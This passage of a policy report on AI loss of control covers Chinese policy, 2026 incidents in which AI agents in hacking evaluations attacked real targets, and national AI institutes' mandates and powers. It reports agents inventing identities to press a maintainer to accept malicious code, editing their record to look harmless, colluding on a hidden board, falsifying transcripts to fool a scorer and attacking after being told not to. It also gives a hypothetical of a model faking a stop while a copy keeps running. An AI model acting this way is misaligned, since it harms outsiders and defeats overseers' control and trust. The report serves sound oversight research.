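The seventh area was collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line in any area. Four of the seven areas (research, replication, deception and collusion) concern what a system might do by itself, a larger share than in the joint American and British tests of late 2024. The researchers drew the red lines themselves, and a different team might have drawn them elsewhere. The results are also well over a year old, and models have since broken into real systems, so the finding on cyber-attacks in particular is out of date.

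Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reached a more alarming conclusion about self-replication in December 2024. They gave software tools to two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to replicate. Meta's model got a separate copy running in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. But the models' files were already on the machine, so the models did not have to steal weights, pay for a server or pass an identity check. The test covers roughly one of the four stages in the British institute's benchmark, and both measure ability rather than inclination.

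CAICT's tests come closer to measuring inclination. Hu Naying, deputy director of safety governance at its AI institute, reported in *AI越界警示* (2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that staff had tried to reproduce the escapes foreign companies disclosed that summer. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. They could also expand the scope of their operations on their own when something blocked their goal. Hu does not name the models or give rates, so outsiders cannot compare these results with the British institute's simulations.

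Hu's term, 行为越界 ("behaviour that crosses the boundary"), is broader than the American "control incident" because it includes cases where a malicious person misled the model or someone misconfigured the environment. Hu cautioned that the cases do not establish that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own. Some of the tests ran with the public products' safeguards turned off, and looking up published test answers is much less serious than breaking into a working system. Hu still thought the gap between what models can do and what restrains them was now clear.

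Part of the remedy is basic engineering, such as disconnecting the network instead of relying on a prompt that tells the model not to go online. Hu also wanted independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and after major updates, and acknowledged that Chinese methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, and for testing during development, still needed work.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, a team at Tsinghua proposed a framework for predicting loss of control, as the technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026). The American institute has assessed several Chinese models, and in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a sandbox at the British institute.

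### Policy or diplomacy

Two statements in November 2026 went beyond the framework. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. The essay said there were signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. It also warned that a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") might leave AI with aims that conflict with human expectations, and so endanger humanity's existence.

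Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) records his view and gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the journal's essay as its own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 in the looser, much less dramatic sense of a burst of intelligence.

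One can reasonably argue that such language is meant mostly for foreigners. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said the two agreed there to do "joint guardrails" on AI. TC260 wrote the framework to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and publishes it in English as well as Chinese. An expert told China Daily that with version 2.0 China was "further aligning with international norms". Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that academic debate on AI governance had little influence on policy, and that the CAC was in no hurry to write new binding laws.

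The warnings do not seem to restrain Chinese companies either. The framework warns about AI that improves itself, but Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

Officials' actions within China support the opposing view, that the concern is at least partly sincere. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have little reason to issue domestic guidelines on blocking and recovering from agents' misbehaviour, or to let a regulator's staff admit on state media that testing has gaps. Even before version 3.0, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework as a roadmap for standards and saw growing concern about loss of control in it. Chinese standards often lead to binding rules. The concern has also remained through three rounds of drafting under different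 lead organisations, becoming more specific each time.

China also has domestic reasons to care about control. The party has an interest in AI systems that do what the authorities want. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning was about foreign attackers, but defences against a hostile AI agent have much in common with defences against a disobedient one.

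China's language about loss of control can serve both diplomacy and policy, since a government can mean what it tells foreigners. The evidence that this language guides policy is fairly good for agents that exceed their permissions, where China has guidelines, tests and a regulator with criteria to apply. The evidence is weak for the extreme loss-of-control scenario. Xi and the party's theorists have described the danger, but no published measure would require a Chinese company to stop training a model because of it.

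Supervision would be a large job in any case, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke argues that the two countries should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. The association could be one channel for this, as its members already know many of the foreign scientists involved. The standards that the planning agency has promised will be better evidence of policy than another essay, particularly if they require developers to look for the behaviour that TC260 described in September and report what they find.

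## Whether loss of control has been shown to be a present risk

In July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real people and companies unconnected to the tests, without being told to. The British institute was running one of the tests. People regained control afterwards, so these events fall well short of the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. People disagree about whether the events count as loss of control at all, and whether they make irreversible loss of control more likely.

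### Three standards of proof

People who argue about whether loss of control is a present risk often apply different standards of proof. The strictest requires actual harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give harm a lot of weight in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, pointing out that misbehaving agents became widely known while they were "still far from causing serious harm". A second standard requires only that a system has shown the relevant behavior, whether or not it caused harm. The US agencies' definition of a control incident uses this second standard.

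The third concerns what a model can do in a laboratory. The British government relied on it in December 2025, when Narayan praised the institute's measurements as "evidence, not speculation" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The White House also relied on it. Weeks after the July attacks, it finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

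A capability score is not enough to show a risk of unintended loss of control, because the system must also be inclined to act on its capabilities. Actual harm is a poor test for irreversible loss of control, because a government that waited for it would recognise the risk too late. The remaining evidence is how systems behave, and until 2026 nearly all of it came from artificial experiments.

### The British institute's incident

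From 25 to 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two practice networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all, and asking each to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

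In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and reused its accounts.

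The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no real-world harm, but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because preventing it had depended on people being careful and not on any technical barrier.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. No one had been watching the evaluation as it ran, so some of the activity had gone unnoticed for days.

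The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents did not attack the institute's own systems. The legal news service Out-Law noted that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

The institute attributed the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents did the same in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute also blamed its own judgement, since it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had some warning, because on 21 July the AI Security Institute had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

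The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and audited past ones for similar behaviour. It also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and asked METR for an independent review. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation and check that every task has a legitimate solution. AISI introduced these changes and live monitoring with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It described the measures as a first phase, and they allowed most evaluations to resume around 1 October.

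### Whether the agent had made an honest mistake

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this confusion explained the attack. An agent on a long task works from a running summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

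With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model therefore probably did not make an honest mistake. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", because every argument they judged invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion let the model finish its task. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. However, the maintainer really was simulated in these follow-up experiments, so a model that recognised this would have been right.

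The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would turn on an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
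| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it ran into difficulties that might not have stopped a more capable model.

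Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but their outputs also mentioned a possible alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since its outputs described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

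### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks based on real software flaws. On 8 July it began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

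Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method, so they looked for ways to make the answers appear legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so the others could learn from the attempt.

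Probably 6% or less of all the agents launched were on the board. Of the 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one the computer had run. All the cases METR found looked like small tests, and where agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed larger falsifications.

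The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended at once early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. This makes it less clear how recoverable the situation was, because the attack may have wound down without operators seeing what was happening and stopping it.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important without saying so. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13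 July.

### How common such incidents are

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. All four happened in evaluations from the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company but compromised a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

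Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 hacking tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 tests. In the British institute's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the institute counted milder actions as well as break-ins and its task was unusually hard. Still, the gap is so large that neither rate is much use for predicting what agents will do in ordinary work.

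The incidents continued after the summer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

### Misaligned agents or careless operators

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as an alignment failure that will get worse as models improve. They argue that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, so agents learn to treat limits as obstacles, and more capable agents get past more of them. Giving a personal opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), METR investigator Ajeya Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Cotra judged it to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and expected that within another six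 months agents would be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company.

The British results support part of this. Models that hold back only because an attack is difficult should attack more often as they become more able. But the trend is not uniform. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, though nobody yet knows how much of that is due to their recognizing the test. The agents also had a narrow aim, to pass a test, which gave them no obvious reason to keep going once it was over. "Halfway to takeover" is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring it.

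Many cybersecurity practitioners, by contrast, think the companies neglected basic precautions. The developer Willison (2026) said that in the British case the institute "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people running the test. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, wrote that the findings don't show that agents are inherently malicious, and proposed familiar remedies such as minimal permissions, tamper-resistant logs and human approval of outside messages.

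The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. The objection has some merit, because "rogue" suggests rebellion, and these agents were trying too hard to do what someone had asked. Moody still found it hard to describe agents pressing one another to make sacrifices without using human terms, and he took the researchers' alarm seriously.

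Poor security explains why the attacks reached real targets, but not why the agents attempted them. An ordinary program with too much network access would not invent people to win a stranger's trust. Better permissions also would not change the finding that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after being told not to. Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame the test conditions, but its own assessment also found that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. According to Out-Law, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the developers, which is hard to reconcile with a government institute publishing an account of its own mistakes.

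Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think 30-year-old security practice is enough, because agents get harder to control as they improve. They would put additional money into AI control before alignment, make companies liable for what their agents do, and defend against specific dangers, starting with hacking. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with improvements in agents.

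They also wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still thought dangerous behaviour would become apparent gradually, and cited as evidence that these agents were bad at hiding what they had done.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people can only cite incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to communicate. Control also depends on monitoring, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Verma (2026) similarly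 argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up.

The safety researchers explain the agents' behaviour better, but Kapoor and Narayanan have the best practical advice of the three camps, because better containment would have helped in every one of these cases and does not require settling why the agents misbehaved.

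### What the incidents establish

Contained, recoverable loss of control has happened. Agents from two leading developers took significant actions against real targets that their operators did not want, and the operators found out late. The British case probably meets the American definition of a control incident even though nobody had forbidden the agents to contact strangers, because that definition covers implicit limits. It may also meet the UN panel's definition, at least for the period before the alarm, when nobody could constrain the agents.

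This is enough to justify including the risk in a security body's remit, even one limited to "demonstrable risks". It is less clear whether the risk meets the harm standard. Agents did break into real systems, which harmed the owners, but the harm was too small to justify a national institute by itself.

Irreversible loss of control remains unproven. A system would have to keep running after people had tried to stop it, which would require finding its own computing power, hiding or defending itself, and having an aim that outlasts its task. In the British case, the agents stopped when staff ended the runs. Models are getting better at some of the skills involved, including hacking, as *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported for the Zero Energy test. But the incidents include no example of an agent with the skills, the aim and the opportunity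 together. They do remove one reason to doubt the risk, by showing that models trained to behave well can deceive or attack people without being told to.

### What further evidence would settle

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the incidents in simulation, changing one thing at a time. If agents stop attacking outsiders once they have solvable tasks and explicit limits, the security practitioners are largely right. If they carry on, as Mythos 5 sometimes did, better instructions won't be enough. But it is hard to build simulations that models don't recognise. In earlier tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, the AI Security Institute could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

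Investigators would also need to see how the behaviour developed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Retraining a model without some of that data could show whether the removed data caused the problem. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation allowed only part of this access. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

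Two other measurements would help assess the risk of irreversible loss of control. The first is how often agents exceed their limits in everyday use, with the filters on and no hacking task, since nearly all the known cases come from security tests. The second is how agents respond when people try to stop them. An institute could run shutdown drills in a sealed environment on capable agents in the middle of long tasks, and record whether they comply, stall or try to preserve their work elsewhere. Repeated compliance by models that did not suspect a test would be good evidence against the worst fears. One well-documented case of an agent that resisted shutdown and kept running would change the argument more than another hundred incidents like those of July.

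## Whether the wording of a mandate changes the work

An institute may do little visible work on loss of control even if its government names the subject in its mandate, or may work on it without being told to. Britain, the United States and South Korea are the best cases for judging how much the wording matters, because each has a recorded starting point and at least two years of later work. The comparison is difficult because the British institute, which publishes the most on loss of control, also has much more money and staff than the other two.

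### What each institute has and does

DSIT, the science department that ran the British institute at the time, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In its accounts for 2025 to 2026, DSIT reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. The Chancellor then promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

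The American institute is far smaller. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put the institute's operating budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that the institute needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding.

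At October 2026 exchange rates, £66 million was about $89 million, or six times the American budget of $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the American budget would pay for 43 people if it were spent on nothing else. That fits a September 2026 count by the Korean newspaper 이데일리 of 34 evaluation staff for the United States, 200 for Britain and six for South Korea. The British number is roughly double DSIT's, perhaps because it includes non-technical staff.

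Figures for the other bodies are incomplete. The personal website hey.paris gives A$29.9 million for Australia. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, an older budget comparison, notes that France and Japan had not announced theirs. Dashes in the table mark unknown figures, not zeros.

| Body | Loss of control in the remit | Budget | Staff | Teams assigned | Published tests | Grants |
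|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Named (2023); omitted from renaming announcement (February 2025); implied in agenda (May 2025) | £66m (2025/26) | Over 100 technical (2025/26) | Control, alignment, model transparency, cyber and autonomous systems | Replication, sandbagging, unsanctioned attacks, monitorability | Over £27m (February 2026) |
| US | Implied (2024); omitted (since June 2025) | About $15m (2026) | 34 evaluators (September 2026) | — | Related work on cheating in tests | — |
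| EU | Named (2025) | €1.8m for outside help on this risk (2025); total — | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | — | — | — |
| Canada | Implied | C$50m over five years (2024), plus C$50m (June 2026) | — | — | — | C$500,000 (2025); C$1m (2026) |
| South Korea | Named at launch (2024) | — | Six evaluators (September 2026) | — | Results kept private | — |
| Japan | Omitted (2024); control of agents added to guide (2026) | — | — | — | — | — |
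| Singapore | Omitted (2024) | — | — | — | Joint tests of agents | — |
| France | Omitted (2025) | — | — | — | Joint tests of agents | — |
| Australia | Omitted (2025) | A$29.9m | — | — | Joint tests of agents | Partner in the UK fund |
| China's association | Omitted, but named in the national framework | — | — | — | Members' tests of replication and deception | — |

The British and South Korean institutes both had loss of control in their original mandates, but one ranks near the top for published tests and the other near the bottom. Budget seems to predict testing better than wording does, though so much data is missing that this is only an impression.

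Researchers who compared the institutes early on found them quite similar. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate, and compares them with those in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* describes the same first wave as concerned mainly with preventing abuse and safeguarding frontier models, and quotes the judgement that the EU's AI Office has a "much broader and stronger mandate".

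This early work can't show whether wording changes output, because the institutes had produced so little by then, but it is a useful baseline. The British, American and Japanese institutes shared a cluster and had much the same kind of mandate, yet within two years they were doing different work. The British institute had teams for control and alignment, the American one was assessing Chinese models, and the Japanese one was writing guides for companies.

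### Britain after the renaming

The announcement that renamed the British institute in February 2025 did not mention loss of control, yet the work on it grew. Grants are a good measure of this growth because their amounts can be compared. The institute's Challenge Fund was worth £5 million, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure as examples of work the fund would support. The Alignment Project followed a few months later and grew to more than five times that size, although the announcement had not mentioned its subject.

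The AI Security Institute's research agenda was a much better guide to its work than the wording of its mandate. By December 2026 the institute had published results on hidden reasoning, sandbagging, sabotage of alignment research and the subversion of controls, all of which the agenda had listed in May 2025. But the institute's researchers wrote the agenda, so it mostly records what they already intended to do.

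Ministers' language has sometimes followed the research too. In November 2026, Burnham warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the warning came from his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He then had the institute publish its briefing letter to him. The Straits Times quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The mission statement on the institute's GOV.UK page still refers only to "the risks posed by advanced AI".

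Ministers did succeed in keeping the institute from working on bias, which they explicitly excluded. This was easy because the institute had published little or nothing on it. A remit can also discourage work that nobody has started. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to help build up British companies that check AI systems, but they accept that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

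### The United States before and after June 2025

In the United States, the wording of the mandate and the institute's work on loss of control moved in almost opposite directions. Biden's order and later memorandum mentioned evading human control and "system autonomy", but the institute's published tests had no domain for either. The mission Lutnick set in June 2025 omitted the subject, yet 16 months later the institute helped write an official definition of a control incident.

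The published tests did change after the new mission. Those from 2024 covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In NIST's list of the institute's publications, the later assessments that name a developer cover models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese. Lutnick had told staff to assess adversaries' systems and look for foreign influence in them, and the DeepSeek evaluation accordingly included a set of politically sensitive questions. Staff free to choose their own safety tests would probably not have started with such questions.

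Even so, the instruction may not be the only reason. Staff can download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results without asking the developer, whereas testing an unreleased American model requires an agreement, and the results may stay confidential. DeepSeek's sudden popularity in early 2025 would also have attracted attention under almost any mandate.

Wording also contributed to the control-incident guidance, but it was the wording of the AI Action Plan rather than of the institute's mission. The plan's clause on incident response led to a project on incidents, and the break-outs of summer 2026 led that project to turn to control.

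### South Korea after the launch

South Korea's institute reportedly listed loss of control as one of three groups of risk when it opened in November 2024. Its known work since then has been on a map of AI risks and on tests mostly relevant to misuse. That work is hard to connect with loss of control, though the institute's unpublished tests may be more closely related.

With six evaluators, the Korean institute could not have done much, whatever the wording of its mandate. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, warned that international cooperation takes staff time, capacity and possibly money from members. A two-day workshop abroad would take little of the British institute's staff time, but it could occupy a good part of the Korean team.

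The Korean wording was also weak, since it comes from press coverage of a launch and didn't oblige anyone to run a test. In the EU, by contrast, companies that sign the code of practice must assess loss of control, and the AI Office has budgeted for outside help in checking their work. This is the best evidence that naming the risk can lead to work on it, though it also suggests that the work results mostly from the duty attached to the name.

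### Other explanations

Differences in budget explain a lot about why Britain does more than South Korea or the United States, but they don't explain why British work on loss of control grew. In 2023 a minister expected the British institute to get about £65 million a year, almost exactly what it received in 2025/26. Money doesn't fully determine the American choices either. IFP thought that even a $26 million institute would lack the capacity to work AI incident response into industry standards. The American institute had a smaller budget but still produced guidance on incident response, with help from two security agencies, and that guidance is at least a step towards standards.

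Staffing is the most convincing explanation for what happened in Britain in 2025. Before the institute had its name, ministers had brought in people who worked on loss of control, and by August 2024 its researchers were planning safety cases on the subject. Several alignment researchers left in 2026, which may have had the opposite effect, although alignment was still a listed priority for the institute.

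However, a mandate's wording can partly affect staffing. A researcher worried about losing control of AI has more reason to take a government salary at an institute whose mandate names the problem. The 2023 founding document may therefore still have affected the work in 2025 through the people it helped attract.

**Access to models.** Access affects what an institute can test before release. When a member of Parliament asked about the government's capacity to research AI that evades human control, Narayan began the March 2026 answer with the institute's collaboration with leading developers. In autumn 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access took 17 days to restore. The institute's remit did not change during that time. Both the British and American institutes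 normally have access, so access can't explain why they chose different subjects.

**Ministers' interest.** Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the new British government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute into the centre of government. Burnham now also chairs a cabinet committee on AI. The White House has taken a closer interest in the American institute too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to two presidential advisers, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the institute.

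The results so far look quite different for the two institutes. The British institute has gained money and a role in emergency planning. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the American one as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. NIST lists the October guidance and a new draft on measuring uplift, so the claim about publishing probably refers to test results. The American mission page kept the same six tasks throughout, so a reader relying on it would have missed a major change in who ran the institute.

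The attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 best explain what the British and American governments did that autumn. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend, including in the British institute's own tests. The American guidance on control incidents appeared less than six weeks later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also links the extra £120 million to concern about the incidents. The two governments had described their institutes' purposes very differently, but both responded by giving them work on the same problem. The incidents can't explain why the British programme grew in 2025, a year before they happened.

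### Work that nobody outside can count

All of these comparisons rely on published work. The British institute says in its agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives", and it gives no details there of its work on dual-use science, which covers chemical and biological risks. Counting the institute's publications therefore probably overstates the share of its effort that goes to loss of control.

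The bias could be in the opposite direction elsewhere. An American test of whether an unreleased model evades oversight might remain confidential under an agreement with the developer, while an assessment of a Chinese model appears on NIST's website. The published record contains almost nothing about the balance of testing in South Korea.

### How much the wording matters

The wording of a mandate appears to have a moderate effect, mostly when it is specific. Staff tend to follow explicit instructions, such as Lutnick's order to assess adversaries' models, and explicit exclusions, such as the British one on bias. Leaving loss of control out of a mandate has done little to stop work on it where staff already cared about the subject or events made it urgent. Mandates that name it without attaching money or a duty have produced few visible results.

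Institutes could make it much easier to judge whether the wording of a mandate changes their work, without revealing classified methods. Each could report once a year how much staff time it spent on each risk and how many evaluations it ran, including those it did not publish. For example, the entry for evading oversight might list 12 evaluations, four of them published, and 9% of staff time. Institutes would also need to keep dated copies of their mission pages and job advertisements, which they often overwrite.

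With about ten institutes, these records would support case studies but little statistical analysis. The timing of changes in staff time could still help show whether the wording mattered. If staff time on loss of control rose only after a new mandate, the wording might well be the cause. If it had already risen the year before, ministers were probably describing work that was under way.

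## Whether institutes without legal powers can act on loss of control

Neither the British nor the American institute can stop a company from releasing a model, even one that has resisted its operators in testing. Both rely on the developer or their own government to act on what they find. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but these apply mainly to models that companies supply in the EU. The attacks of July 2026 happened during testing, so a power to block releases would not have prevented them.

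### A worrying result ten days before release

Suppose an institute is testing a model that is due for release in ten days. In 6 of 100 simulated runs, the model responds to a stop command by reporting that it has stopped, while a second copy keeps working. The developer thinks its own safeguards would catch this and wants to keep to its schedule.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it | The developer and ministers | The developer, the Commerce Department and the White House | The developer and the Commission |
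| Who decides whether to publish | The institute, which answers to ministers | In practice, the White House | The Commission, within the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Who can delay the release | The developer | The developer, or the administration through export controls and informal requests | The developer; the Commission can restrict a model, but probably not within ten days |

In Britain, the developer would probably take the result seriously. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But a company that disagreed with the institute could go ahead anyway. In the Cabinet Office press release in October 2026, Narayan advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This leaves the developer to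 judge whether its controls are adequate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

The American government restricted access to some models in 2026, but its institute played little part. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential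 advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the evaluations had little influence on it.

A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases. That may be formally true, but a company that has just seen the government block a rival's model may not feel free to refuse a request. In the hypothetical case, then, officials in Washington could stop the release, but none of them would have to look at the test result first.

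### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act's duties for suppliers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If the AI Office were worried about the model with the second copy, it could take increasingly forceful steps:

1. **Ask for information.** The company has to hand over its technical documentation and test results.
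2. **Examine the model.** If the documents don't settle the matter, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code.
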